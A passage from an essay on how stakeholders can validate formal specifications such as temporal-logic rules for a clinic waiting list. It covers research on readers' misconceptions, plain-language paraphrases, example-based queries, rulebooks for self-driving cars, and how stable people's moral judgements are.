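Siu and colleagues also checked whether other researchers had evidence for calling their specifications readable. They searched a database for papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned interpretability or similar terms, and found 25 that made the claim. Three cited social science to support it, but none of the 25 had tested it on anyone other than their own authors. The search used a few keywords and one database, so it could have missed a paper that did test it.

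Readability ratings do not fill the gap. Seventeen graduate students trained in the specification language rated specifications generated by *SpecSyn* (2026), a system that uses a language model, about as helpful for understanding a program as the reference versions. Such ratings are useful for comparing tools, but the capture-the-flag players also rated English text highly and got no more answers right with it.

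### Making people construct examples

Teachers have long found that students learn more by working with material than by only reading it. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in a follow-up from the same laboratory, also called *STL*, with 55 people, again mostly from the general public. In this simpler game, Blue had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Participants chose between two answers, valid and invalid, so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

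Two of the three groups had to support each answer by moving the blue player around the map. Participants in these groups had to produce three winning runs that obeyed a specification before calling it valid, but only one losing run that obeyed it before calling it invalid. One of these two groups also received automatic feedback on whether each run obeyed the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Gave up |
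|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes | 4 of 17 |
| Constructing runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes | 3 of 18 |
| Constructing runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes | 1 of 16 |

The remaining four participants talked through their reasoning aloud, and the researchers analysed them separately. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. With about 15 people left in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of ten points, so constructing examples may still help. But the results do show that doubling the time people spend on a specification doesn't guarantee a good judgement. The accuracy figures also exclude the people who gave up, who would probably have lowered them.

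The runs people drew suggest what went wrong. In the group without feedback, people who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely than those who correctly rejected it to have drawn runs that obeyed it. So many of them had understood the rule well enough to follow it, but hadn't looked for a way to lose while obeying it. Some of the people who correctly rejected a specification did so because of a run that it actually forbade.

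One participant described a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A stakeholder can do the same with the clinic's program. The organiser could ask, "How could a program obey this rule and still treat a patient badly?" rather than "Do you approve of this rule?" Hurley and colleagues recommend training people to look for such cases, and wonder whether lawyers or compliance officers would be better at it than laypeople or formal-methods experts. Nobody appears to have tried this yet.

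These percentages may not hold in a clinic, for two reasons. First, the follow-up found no significant effect of whether a specification was valid, so the approval bias may depend on how one asks the question. Second, the players had a precise definition of winning, but a receptionist has no precise definition of a good waiting list, which makes it harder to say, even afterwards, whether she judged correctly. She does have years of experience, which should help her think of cases, while the game was unfamiliar to the players.

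### Misreadings among trained readers

Training reduces errors, but many remain. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research behind *Little Tricky Logic* after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing temporal logic, and neither he nor the audience noticed. They tested students in an applied logic course over several years, and 29 researchers who had used temporal logic before. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and decided whether a given trace satisfied a formula. The table gives the share of wrong answers for the two translation tasks.

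| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| From English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

One of the most common misconceptions concerns the word "until". Suppose the clinic holds an appointment slot until the patient confirms it, and an engineer writes:

*held* U *confirmed*

In temporal logic, this means that the patient confirms on some day, and the clinic holds the slot on every day before that. Each row of the next table is a trace.

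| Trace | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Every later day | Satisfies the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | held | held | confirmed | booked | Yes |
| 2 | held | held | held | held | No, because she never confirms |
| 3 | held | held | held and confirmed | held | Yes |

Many readers wrongly accept trace 2. In everyday English, "we'll hold it until you confirm" does not imply that you will confirm, but the formula requires it. About half of the students in 2021 and 9 of the 11 in 2022 made this mistake. It matters a good deal for the clinic because no program can make a patient confirm. An engineer who wants to allow trace 2 needs a different operator, called weak until. A smaller group of readers makes the opposite error and rejects trace 3 because they assume that the hold must end once the patient confirms, which the formula does not require.

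When people write formulas, the most frequent mistake is to leave out "always". Take a rule that a letter goes out the day after staff remove a patient from the list. The correct formula is

G (*removed* → X *letter*)

where G means "always" and X means "on the next day". Without the G, the formula constrains only the first day. A program that sends a letter for a removal on its first day of operation, and never sends another, would pass verification. Every one of the researchers' writing questions drew at least one answer with an "always" missing.

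Further work on the same logic, and on a variant for traces that end, had similar results. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)*, sorted the errors in more than 3,000 responses into 14 categories and found many errors among people attending a specialist symposium.

The gap between the two rows of error rates supports having stakeholders read rules rather than write them. But the reading score probably overstates how well people understand the rules. Someone who translates *held* U *confirmed* as "the slot is held until the patient confirms" gives an acceptable answer but may still believe that trace 2 is allowed. Greenman and colleagues added the questions about traces partly for this reason. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found signs of the same difficulty as in their own experiment. Participants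 tended to do worse on traces that broke the formula than on traces that satisfied it.

Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996) found, in *Reasoning about formal software specifications*, that many of the mistakes people make with logic in ordinary language also occur when the logic is explicit. According to Siu and colleagues' summary of this line of research, computer scientists trained in Z, a specification language, showed matching bias, treating a case as relevant because it used the same words as the rule. For example, to check the rule "if a patient is urgent, the clinic sees her within a week", a reader with this bias looks at the urgent patients and the patients seen within a week. The patients who need checking are the urgent ones and those who waited longer than a week, since any of the latter who turns out to be urgent breaks the rule.

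The same research found that readers reasoned less strictly when a specification referred to familiar real-world things, because they relied on what they already knew about them. A receptionist's experience may therefore mislead her as well as help her. If she knows that the clinic never deletes patients, she may read the rule as though it forbade deletion.

### Languages close to English

One response to these difficulties is to keep the exact meaning but make the text look like ordinary language. SLEEC rules do this with words such as "when" and "unless", as does FRETish, a restricted form of English that NASA researchers use for requirements. In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate free text into FRETish, which a fixed procedure then turns into temporal logic. The model makes fewer errors this way than when it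 writes the logic directly, which is a good argument for such languages even if no stakeholder reads them.

Familiar words can also mislead human readers. In FRETish, "upon" triggers a response when a condition first becomes true, and "whenever" triggers it every time the condition is true. Suppose a requirement says that a patient who hasn't answered a letter should get a phone call the next day. With "upon", she gets one call, but with "whenever", she gets a call after every day the letter is still unanswered. Few patients on a panel would guess that the two words differ in this way.

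Greenman and colleagues saw this happen in Electrum, a version of temporal logic that uses English words in place of symbols. In Electrum, "after" meant "in the next state" and took one statement, which followed it. Students wrote formulas such as "red after not red", with a statement on each side, as they would in English. The tool accepted these formulas but gave them a meaning the students had not intended. Readers who see an unfamiliar symbol at least know to look it up. The researchers renamed "after" to "next_state", which is uglier but seems to have helped.

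In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) take the idea further with a formal query language. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs that a language model writes in Ansible, a language for setting up servers. The user describes a task, such as installing a package, in ordinary words, and the system expresses it as a query that reads much like English but has an exact definition. Once the user confirms that the query is what she meant, a verifier checks the model's code against it. On 21 tasks, the verifier confirmed correct code in 83 per cent of cases and identified incorrect code in 92 per cent.

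These figures measure the verifier, though, and the approach depends on the user's confirmation. The Lincoln Laboratory results give reason to doubt that confirmation, because translating symbols into English did not help anyone there. Councilman and colleagues could fairly reply that their language also describes a task in the user's own concepts and at the level of detail she would use. That might well help, and an experiment with users could settle the question.

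The level of detail has a price. Someone who asks for a new file at a certain location has said nothing about who may read it, and a query at the same level won't say so either. Let U be the set of programs that the user would accept and Q the set that the query allows. Councilman and colleagues expect that

U ⊆ Q

because some of what the user wants never gets into her description. The query will therefore usually be over-permissive, and a user who reads it carefully and finds nothing wrong may be quite right that every line is correct.

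### Whether the paraphrase is faithful

Another option is to leave the formula as it is and show stakeholders a plain-language explanation. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), a language model produces a formula from a requirement, then writes a short explanation that connects parts of the requirement with parts of the formula, so that people without training can judge whether the formula matches the requirement. The study also considers a tool that draws the formula as a timeline.

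A patient who approves such an explanation has compared it with what she wants. Her approval extends to the formula only if the explanation and the formula mean the same thing, and their meanings can differ in several ways. Suppose patients want the program to remove someone who misses two appointments in a row.

- The model misunderstands the request and writes a formula that counts any two missed appointments. Its explanation says "any two missed appointments, even years apart". A patient can catch this error, because the explanation states it openly.
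- The model writes the same wrong formula, but its explanation says "after two missed appointments". Each patient will read her own meaning into the phrase and approve.
- The formula is wrong and the explanation is right. The explanation says "two in a row", the patients approve, and the program removes people who missed one appointment in March and another in November.

When one model writes both texts, a single misreading can easily affect both, just as it can when one model writes both the code and its specification.

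A fixed procedure can instead produce the paraphrase by translating the formula piece by piece. This rules out the last kind of error if the procedure is correct. But the English text in the capture-the-flag experiment was a close translation of this sort, and it didn't help. Hurley and colleagues left natural language out of their follow-up, citing Vinter and colleagues' finding that people apply everyday habits of interpretation to text that needs strict logic. Paraphrases that explain the formula more freely seem to help more, but also to need more checking.

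A team can check a freer paraphrase by having a second translator, human or machine, turn it back into logic without seeing the original formula. Software can then test whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, at least one translation is wrong. Even if they match, the paraphrase may still mislead, because an ambiguous word can survive the round trip. Two engineers may both translate "until" in the strict sense, which requires the patient to confirm eventually, while patients reading the same paraphrase believe that nobody has to confirm anything. It therefore helps to show a few example traces beside the paraphrase and say whether each satisfies the formula, using a solver to compute the answers directly from the formula. Reading "if the patient never confirms, this rule is broken" would surprise most people, and their surprise would reveal the misunderstanding to the organiser.

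### Constraints on the screen

Many people who will never read a specification are perfectly able to say what should happen when they press a button. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, build on this for people who have an AI agent write a web application for them and cannot read the code. In one of their examples, the user of a shopping site enters a discount code, and the site displays "Discount applied!" but never changes the total. With FlowCheck, the user clicks on the box for the code and then on the total, to state that the first should affect the second. The tool converts this into a constraint of the form

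P(*event* | *action*) = 1

which means that the event must follow the action on every path through the code. With 0 in place of 1, it must never follow. A program then searches the code for violations, and the screen displays each constraint as a line between the elements it connects.

To test the tool, Vir and colleagues generated four applications modelled on well-known sites, wrote 14 to 21 constraints for each, and had an agent introduce 30 faults. FlowCheck found all 30 without a false alarm. The researchers also asked three language models to find bugs in the same code, and the best of them found 26. The comparison slightly favours FlowCheck, which had the constraints that the faults were designed to break, while the models had to work out what the application should do from a list of features. The test does show that the translation from constraints to code analysis works. Vir and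 colleagues have not yet tested whether ordinary users can write the right constraints or understand the results, but they say they plan to.

The researchers deliberately chose a less expressive language. In an earlier study, they had AI systems build applications, and the language could fully express and check 11 of the 23 faults that turned up. It traces where a value comes from but not what the code computes with it, so code that applies a 2 per cent discount instead of 20 per cent could pass the check.

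The clinic would run into these limits quickly. Its receptionists could state that clicking "Remove" must always save a reason. But the program that deletes patients overnight would satisfy this constraint, because nobody clicks anything. Someone would have to think of a second constraint, that only the "Remove" button may change the list. The receptionists could not express the promise of an appointment within 30 days, because it depends on time and exact values. The language also relies on pointing at the screen, so it doesn't suit people who never use the screen, such as the daughter who drives her father to the clinic.

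Some evidence suggests that laypeople can handle temporal logic through a graphical interface. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, an interface that lets people put questions to a program that has learned to drive among other cars. Users describe a starting situation, an ending situation, and any constraint on what happens in between, and the interface turns this into a temporal-logic query. Participants with no training in logic could mostly form suitable queries and understand the answers, although some found the instructions hard.

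Some participants confused a car behind the agent with a car in front of it. Others did not understand the constraint on what happens in between, and most often chose to ignore it. Ignoring it matters little when someone is exploring how a program drives, but in a specification that constraint is often the main requirement. For example, "From the day she joins the list until her appointment, the program never moves a patient behind someone who joined later and is no more urgent" consists almost entirely of such a constraint.

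### Asking about single cases

A stakeholder may not need to read the rule at all. If an engineer has two candidate formulas, A and B, a solver can look for a trace that satisfies exactly one of them:

(A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B)

The stakeholder says whether the trace is acceptable, and the answer eliminates at least one candidate. Comparing candidates in pairs can take up to n − 1 questions for n candidates. Mendoza and colleagues choose each trace so that about half of the remaining candidates allow it, which cuts the number of questions to roughly log₂ n, or about 4 instead of 15 for 16 candidates. They also split requirements into smaller parts so that each trace involves only a few variables. Compared with earlier methods, this reduced validation effort by a factor of 2.5 on average for requirements with more than ten candidates.

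Such questions expose differences that people would miss in the text. In an example from *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user of a delivery robot accepts a run in which the robot picks up an object and then delivers it, and rejects one in which both happen at the same moment. The obvious rule, "always, if the robot picks something up, it eventually delivers it", would on its own allow the rejected run, because "eventually" in temporal logic includes the present. The user doesn't need to know this, because the software can work out from her two answers that it must keep looking.

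The best evidence for this approach comes from TiCoder, a Microsoft system that has users check example inputs and outputs. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes the system and a study of how it affects Python developers judging AI-written code. TiCoder uses a language model to write several candidate programs for the same request, then looks for inputs that give different outputs. If the request is to find the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might prompt the user to say whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. Answering "no" indicates that the result should contain no repeats, so TiCoder discards every candidate that keeps them. The user can also answer "undefined" for cases they neither accept nor reject.

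According to Lahiri, the fifteen professional developers in the study judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with TiCoder and 40 per cent without it. This improvement is far larger than any the Lincoln Laboratory teams observed. The developers also reported a lower mental load with TiCoder, and most preferred to work with it. However, the sample was small, the tasks were short benchmark problems, and the developers were judging code rather than a specification. They also already understood basic programming concepts, such as what it means for a function to return a list.

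With this method, participants judge only cases on which the candidates differ, so adding participants does not help to find a rule that every candidate lacks. Consider the clinic's appointment slots again, with strict "until" and weak "until" as the only candidates. They differ on the trace in which the patient never confirms and the clinic holds the slot for ever. A sensible patient rejects this trace, since someone else could have used the slot. Her answer eliminates weak "until" and leaves the strict version, which requires every patient to confirm. But she wanted the clinic to release the slot after a week, and she was never asked about that rule because no candidate contained it. Candidates all written by one language model are quite likely to share an omission of this kind.

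*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* partly addresses this problem by also asking the user whether something required is missing. The patient could then mention the week. An organiser can do the same with any of these methods by allowing answers other than yes or no. A larger, more deliberately chosen sample of cases would also help.

The evidence so far comes from two groups, people with technical training and laypeople. The good results for questions about single cases come from professional programmers. The work on misconceptions also concerns trained people (programmers, students of logic and researchers), who still make many errors. Most participants in the two Lincoln Laboratory experiments were laypeople, and the results were poor. Laypeople did better with ASQ-IT but tended to skip the constraints. Nobody has yet shown that patients or carers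 can reliably validate a specification by any of these methods. Questions about single cases seem the most promising, since answering them requires judging only one event and no logic.

Until somebody runs that study, an organiser can measure how well a particular panel finds errors by planting some, as the Catala researchers did with their law students. For example, the organiser might hide ten rules with known flaws among the clinic's real ones, and the panel might catch six. If the panel also finds three flaws in the real rules, a rough estimate is that those rules contain five (3 ÷ 0.6), so two remain. This assumes that real flaws are as easy to spot as planted ones, which is probably optimistic. But if the panel approves all ten planted rules, its approval of the real ones is little evidence that they are correct.

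## Testing the specification against people's judgements of cases

A patient's judgements of a few well-chosen traces can show which of two draft rules they prefer. Estimating how often the finished specification departs from what people want takes a larger sample, chosen without regard to where the drafters expect problems. Participants still judge only what happened in each case, without seeing the rule.

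### From verdicts to error rates

The clinic could draw 200 traces from its records, describe each in a few plain sentences, and ask a panel of patients and staff whether the outcome was acceptable. A program would then check each trace against the specification. The results in the table are invented.

| | Specification allows the trace | Specification forbids the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Panel accepts the trace | 168 | 12 |
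| Panel rejects the trace | 8 | 12 |

The specification agrees with the panel on 180 of the 200 traces, or 90 per cent. But a specification that allows everything would also score 90 per cent, because the panel accepts 180 traces. The organiser should therefore report the two kinds of error separately. The specification wrongly forbids 12 of the 180 traces that the panel accepts (about 7 per cent) and wrongly allows 8 of the 20 that the panel rejects (40 per cent).

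The source of the traces limits which errors the test can find. Records contain only what the old system did, and it may never have deleted anyone on the thirtieth day. The organiser can also use a solver to generate traces from the specification, since a program that obeys the specification could produce any of them.

The drafters should use the panel's verdicts to repair the rules. After that, agreement on those cases proves little, because a specification could match all 200 by listing them. So before drafting starts, the organiser should set some cases aside at random and hide them from the drafters until the final test. Cases that differ only in small details should be either all hidden or all shown, because drafters who have seen one have in effect seen the others. If the drafters change a rule because of a hidden case, they will need new cases for the next test.

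### Correct outputs and altered outputs

Researchers who study specifications written by language models measure the same two errors, usually without a panel. Lahiri describes a method that needs only a set of tests, each pairing an input with a correct output. The specification should accept every correct output. Software then alters the outputs to make them wrong, and the specification's score is the share it rejects. Both checks work before anyone has written the program.

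The Dafny specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists and forbade repeats. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts the correct output, [2, 3]. If the altered outputs are [2, 3, 4], [2] and the empty list, the specification rejects only the first, so it scores one in three.

Lahiri reports that these measures exposed three mislabelled and two inconsistent specifications in a hand-labelled collection. Conditions written by GPT-4 scored substantially higher on both measures than those written by GPT-3.5 or CodeLlama. Another project used the measures to filter training data for a model that proves Rust programs correct, and reported proof accuracy 3.6 times that of GPT-4o. This is a good sign that the measures pick out useful specifications, but it does not show that anyone wants what those specifications require.

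A high score also means little if the alterations are unrealistic. Lahiri wants them to resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems make. Real bugs meet that standard, and Zhang, Wang and Zhai (2025) used them in *Breaking the Myth*. They took the bugs from Defects4J, the Java collection on which an earlier study's conditions had caught one bug in eight. They inserted each model-written condition into two versions of a program, one with a known bug and one with the bug fixed, and ran the tests on both. They counted a condition as correct if every test succeeded on the fixed version, and as catching the bug if any test failed on the buggy one.

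They had trained a small model on about 1,500 examples. Its conditions compiled and held on the fixed version for 43.0 per cent of the functions, and caught about 11.0 per cent of the bugs. For the other functions, the conditions failed to compile or rejected correct behaviour. Larger and newer models may do better, but these results don't justify skipping the checks.

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples contains both errors. A function inserts text into a web page and must replace characters such as "<" with codes so that the page displays properly. An earlier system wrote the condition that the output must contain the original text. Zhang and colleagues point out that this condition would accept a program that leaves "<" unchanged. It would also reject a correct program, because the output would contain the code instead. A test with the text "Hello" would reveal neither error, since it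 has no characters to replace.

The clinic can alter traces in the same way. Suppose the panel accepts a trace in which a patient joins the list, sees a clinician on day 12 and leaves the list. The clinic's original rule said that nobody on the list joined it more than 30 days ago. Three alterations would test it:

- The appointment moves to day 45, and the patient stays on the list until then. The rule rejects this trace.
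- The appointment disappears, but the patient still leaves the list on day 12. The rule accepts this trace.
- A less urgent patient who joined later takes the slot, and the original patient waits until day 28. The rule accepts this trace too.

The rule again scores one in three. If the test had used a hundred variations on lateness, the rule would have scored almost perfectly while still allowing appointments to be deleted. A missing appointment is plainly wrong, but the clinic can't be sure patients would object to the change of order. The panel therefore also has to judge any altered trace that reasonable people could accept.

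### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

Accepting or rejecting a trace is too coarse when every available option breaks some rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) present a format for such cases in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, and used it for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is 0 if the car obeys the rule. A speed rule that recorded only whether the car had exceeded the limit would give the same score whether or not the car then slowed down, so the rule can instead count the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, the score can be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies.

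A rulebook ranks its rules, but only partially. It can put one rule above another, give them equal rank, or leave them unranked. Write r(x) for the score that rule r gives to outcome x. Then x is at least as good as y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some higher-ranked rule r′ has r′(x) < r′(y).

In words, wherever x is worse than y, it must be better on something more important.

Suppose an obstacle partly blocks a car's lane. The car can squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane line and leave more room. If the rulebook leaves "stay in lane" and "keep clear of obstacles" unranked, it does not determine which the car should do. The car squeezes past if lane-keeping ranks higher and crosses the line if clearance does. A stakeholder can discuss that ranking without reading any formula.

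Censi and colleagues suggest that national regulation, based on public discourse, should ideally set the priorities between conflicting rules, and that developers should rank whatever remains open. The public therefore needs to know what it has left unranked, because the developers' choices can matter a great deal. In one example from Censi and colleagues, the rulebook puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause. The car therefore hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than swerve into an oncoming vehicle, though a passenger might care more about who gets hurt than about who is at fault.

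### The Reasonable Crowd

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), from the self-driving company Motional, is the fullest comparison of such a specification with people's judgements. The researchers made videos of a simulated car driving through 92 traffic scenarios in 576 ways. They showed 65 online workers pairs of videos from the same scenario and asked which driving was more reasonable. The workers gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs. The researchers combined the answers into a score for each video and treated the higher-scoring video in a pair as the crowd's choice.

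Experts had written a rulebook without access to these data. Its 14 rules covered collisions, distance from pedestrians and vehicles, speed, and lane position. Most choices were between imperfect options, since the car broke four rules per video on average and obeyed all of them in only about 4 per cent of the videos. Helou and colleagues compared the rulebook with statistical models trained on the crowd's choices, and tested those models on scenarios left out of training.

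| Method | Agreement with the crowd's choice |
|---|---|
| Rulebook, on the pairs it could rank | 78.9% |
| Rulebook, with a small decision tree for the other pairs | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |
| Median worker | 84.1% |

The rulebook could not rank 118 of the pairs, mostly because it did not rank distance on the car's left against distance on its right. Overall it did nearly as well as the learned models, which is impressive for a hand-written list. However, random guessing would score 50 per cent, and even with the decision tree, the rulebook agreed with the crowd less often than about three quarters of the workers did.

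Some of the shortfall comes from pairs that divided the workers. When they split 60–40 or closer, the rulebook with its decision tree matched the majority in 57 per cent of pairs. When more than 90 per cent of them agreed, it matched in 87 per cent. The rulebook still got roughly 100 of these nearly unanimous pairs wrong, about a quarter of all its errors. Differences of opinion cannot explain those errors, but some may have occurred because the videos didn't always show clearly whether there had been a collision.

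A test that leaves out close calls will produce higher scores. *DriveJudge* (2026) evaluates measures of driving quality on 862 pairs, which GPT-4 labelled and people checked, after removing the pairs without a clear preference. This is a fair way to find obvious failures. But values are most likely to conflict in the removed pairs, so an organiser should report those pairs separately.

The individual disagreements are more useful than the overall score for revising a specification. Helou and colleagues found four kinds of fault by examining these disagreements.

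| What the workers chose | Fault in the rulebook |
|---|---|
| All 14 preferred a car that kept its lane to one that changed lanes to avoid a pedestrian on the pavement | The required distance was probably too large |
| 33 of 34 preferred a slower car to a much faster one near a pedestrian on the road | The distance rule took too little account of speed |
| 13 of 20 preferred one way of driving past pedestrians on a crossing | A rule about giving way at crossings was missing |
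| All 14 preferred a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed far too close to a vehicle | Strict ranking let a trivial breach of one rule outweigh a serious breach of another |

Specifications that agreed better with the crowd were not always safer. In one pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. The rulebook and 29 of 34 workers ranked hitting the vehicle as the better outcome, but the random forest, the most accurate model in the table, ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid this problem by learning people's preferences only within traffic rules written in temporal logic. They tried the method in a pilot study with a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. The clinic could likewise let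 the panel's verdicts adjust a deadline but never the rule that staff must record a reason for each removal.

Motional's cases were also narrow. The weather was always sunny, there were no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and other road users did not react to the car. The workers chose the more reasonable of two videos, so they could not say that both were unacceptable. An organiser has to let people reject both options to find out whether a specification is good enough, rather than just better than an alternative.

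Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, tested a newer rulebook against the same judgements. The rulebook sorts 19 rules into groups, such as safety and passenger comfort, so that people can rank a few groups instead of every pair of rules. It agreed with the crowd on 80.9 per cent of the pairs people had judged. They attribute much of the remaining disagreement to natural variation in human judgement, though the earlier rulebook's errors on pairs where people nearly all agreed suggest that variation is not the only cause.

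They then chose the best ranking for each scenario separately, which raised agreement to about 86 per cent. This figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the same judgements appear to have been used both to select the rankings and to score them. Each scenario has an average of about 18 pairs, and the four groups that could move have 24 possible orders, so the best order would match the judgements partly by chance. Testing the rankings on held-out cases from each scenario would show how much of the gain is real.

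### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the clinic's specification agrees with the panel on all 200 hidden cases. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the usual upper bound:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

If the panel agrees with the specification in all 200 cases, the organiser can say with 95 per cent confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 1.5 per cent. For n cases without a disagreement, this upper bound is approximately 3/n, so a bound of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 cases. If the panel disagrees in 4 of the 200 cases, the observed rate is 2 per cent but the upper bound is about 4.5 per cent.

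For a clinic with 10,000 referrals a year, a rate of 1.5 per cent would still mean 150 disputed outcomes. The bound also assumes that the organiser draws the cases independently and at random from those the system will meet. Traces from a solver are useful for finding faults, but they don't satisfy that condition, and neither do near-copies. Motional's 1,682 pairs came from 92 scenarios, so they carry less information than 1,682 separate situations would.

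Random sampling often misses rare, dangerous situations. If one arises in one referral out of 1,000, a random sample of 200 will miss it with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent, so the organiser needs to look for such cases deliberately. Chang and colleagues built 27 near-accident scenarios from collision reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had published. They added 200 common scenarios, chosen so that every scenario they left out closely resembled one they kept. They used both sets to test driving software, but a panel could judge cases chosen in the same way. The clinic could start with its complaints and incident reports.

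Results for severe cases need to be reported separately. Suppose the panel rejects what the specification allows in 12 of 100 severe cases, and severe cases make up 0.1 per cent of all referrals. These failures would add only 0.012 percentage points to the overall error rate, so a reader who saw only that rate would not notice them.

### Groups hidden by an average

An average over people can hide as much as an average over cases. If 95 members of a panel of 100 accept every outcome that the specification allows and the other 5 reject every one, each case gets 95 per cent approval and the majority always agrees with the specification. At the clinic, those five might be people who cannot read the letters. The average would be the same if each member rejected a different 5 per cent of the cases, but then no one would be outvoted on every case.

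The organiser can detect this by counting each member's rejections and by reporting results for separate groups. It is best to name the groups before looking at the data, because someone who compares 20 arbitrary pairs of groups has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" difference by luck. Small groups also need extra members. Five people who each judge 200 cases supply 1,000 verdicts, but another five people might judge differently.

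No analysis can recover the views of a group that the organiser excluded. Motional accepted only workers who reported more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America. That requirement makes sense for judging a car's manoeuvres, but several of the rules concern the distance a car should keep from pedestrians, and people who can't drive had no say in those. Once an organiser has found a group that objects, how much its objection should count depends on the voting rule.

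### Answers that change between sessions

The calculations so far assume that a person would judge the same case the same way each time. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested that assumption by asking people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

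When nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, individuals gave their usual answer about 99 per cent of the time. For the controversial pairs in the larger study, this fell to between 86 and 88 per cent. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six repeated pairs. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They changed their answers most when they seemed to give the two patients similar priority.

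Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the figure of about 74 per cent for models of different people. Models of an artificial participant who always answered consistently agreed on only about 88 per cent, so some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from the fitting.

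This puts a ceiling on how well any specification can score. Let d be the rate at which the specification departs from people's usual answers, and e the rate at which people themselves depart from them. If the two kinds of departure are independent, the test will show a disagreement rate of

d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e

When e is 13 per cent, a specification that perfectly matched everyone's usual answers would still seem wrong in 13 per cent of the controversial cases. If the test shows 20 per cent disagreement, the formula gives a d of about 9.5 per cent. Asking each person three times and taking their most frequent answer would cut e to about 4.6 per cent, if the lapses are independent.

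Repetition helps less if people have really changed their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the kidney study and analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. Relying on fewer facts could mean that a person had worked out what mattered to her, in which case her later answers deserve more weight, or that she was tired of comparing kidney patients, in which case her earlier ones do.

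The organiser could therefore repeat some cases a week later and ask anyone whose answer changed to explain why. If the person mentions a new consideration, that suggests a real change of mind. If she can't explain the change, the case is probably a close call for her, and her verdict is weak evidence against the specification. Some of these cases are still worth keeping, because close calls show most precisely where people draw the line. Boerstler and colleagues add that the choice between two patients matters to the patients even if the judge is indifferent.

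Participants in these studies had nothing at stake, and Boerstler and colleagues warn that doctors or kidney patients might answer differently. Clinic patients judging a missed appointment could give steadier answers because they know the situation, or less steady ones because a recent bad experience is on their minds. An organiser can measure this with their own panel, though it requires a second session.

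### Wording, reasons and missing cases

Verdicts also depend on how the organiser describes a case. "The program removed a patient who was waiting for treatment" and "The program gave an unused slot to the next patient" could describe the same trace. The organiser can randomly split the panel in half and give each half one description. If the halves disagree more than chance would explain, the panel has not settled the case, and the organiser should present both sides of the case together. Smaller cues may matter too. For a survey about self-driving cars, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) avoided labels such as "first" and "left" to reduce the influence of order. It also required participants to state their confidence and reasons before moving to the next pair.

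Reasons matter because a specification can reach the right verdict for a reason that nobody shares. Chang and colleagues changed how their rulebook decides which vehicles count as ahead of the car or beside it. Only 23 of its preferences changed, and its agreement with the crowd barely moved, but in 251 cases a different rule now decided the outcome. Two specifications with the same score can give different verdicts on new cases. Suppose patients accept a removal because the man had ample warning, while the rule permits it because he missed two appointments. The patients and the rule would disagree about someone who missed two appointments without a warning.

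Comments can also point to a missing rule. In one of Motional's scenarios, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The newer rulebook favoured swerving to keep its distance, while most workers preferred the car to hold its course. With no comments to draw on, Chang and colleagues infer from the workers' choices that people didn't blame the car for being close to pedestrians who had approached it, which suggests a rule about responsibility. Helou and colleagues recommend that future studies ask for a comment after each choice. People do not always know their own reasons, so the organiser should treat a comment as a hypothesis and test it with new cases that vary only the fact it mentions.

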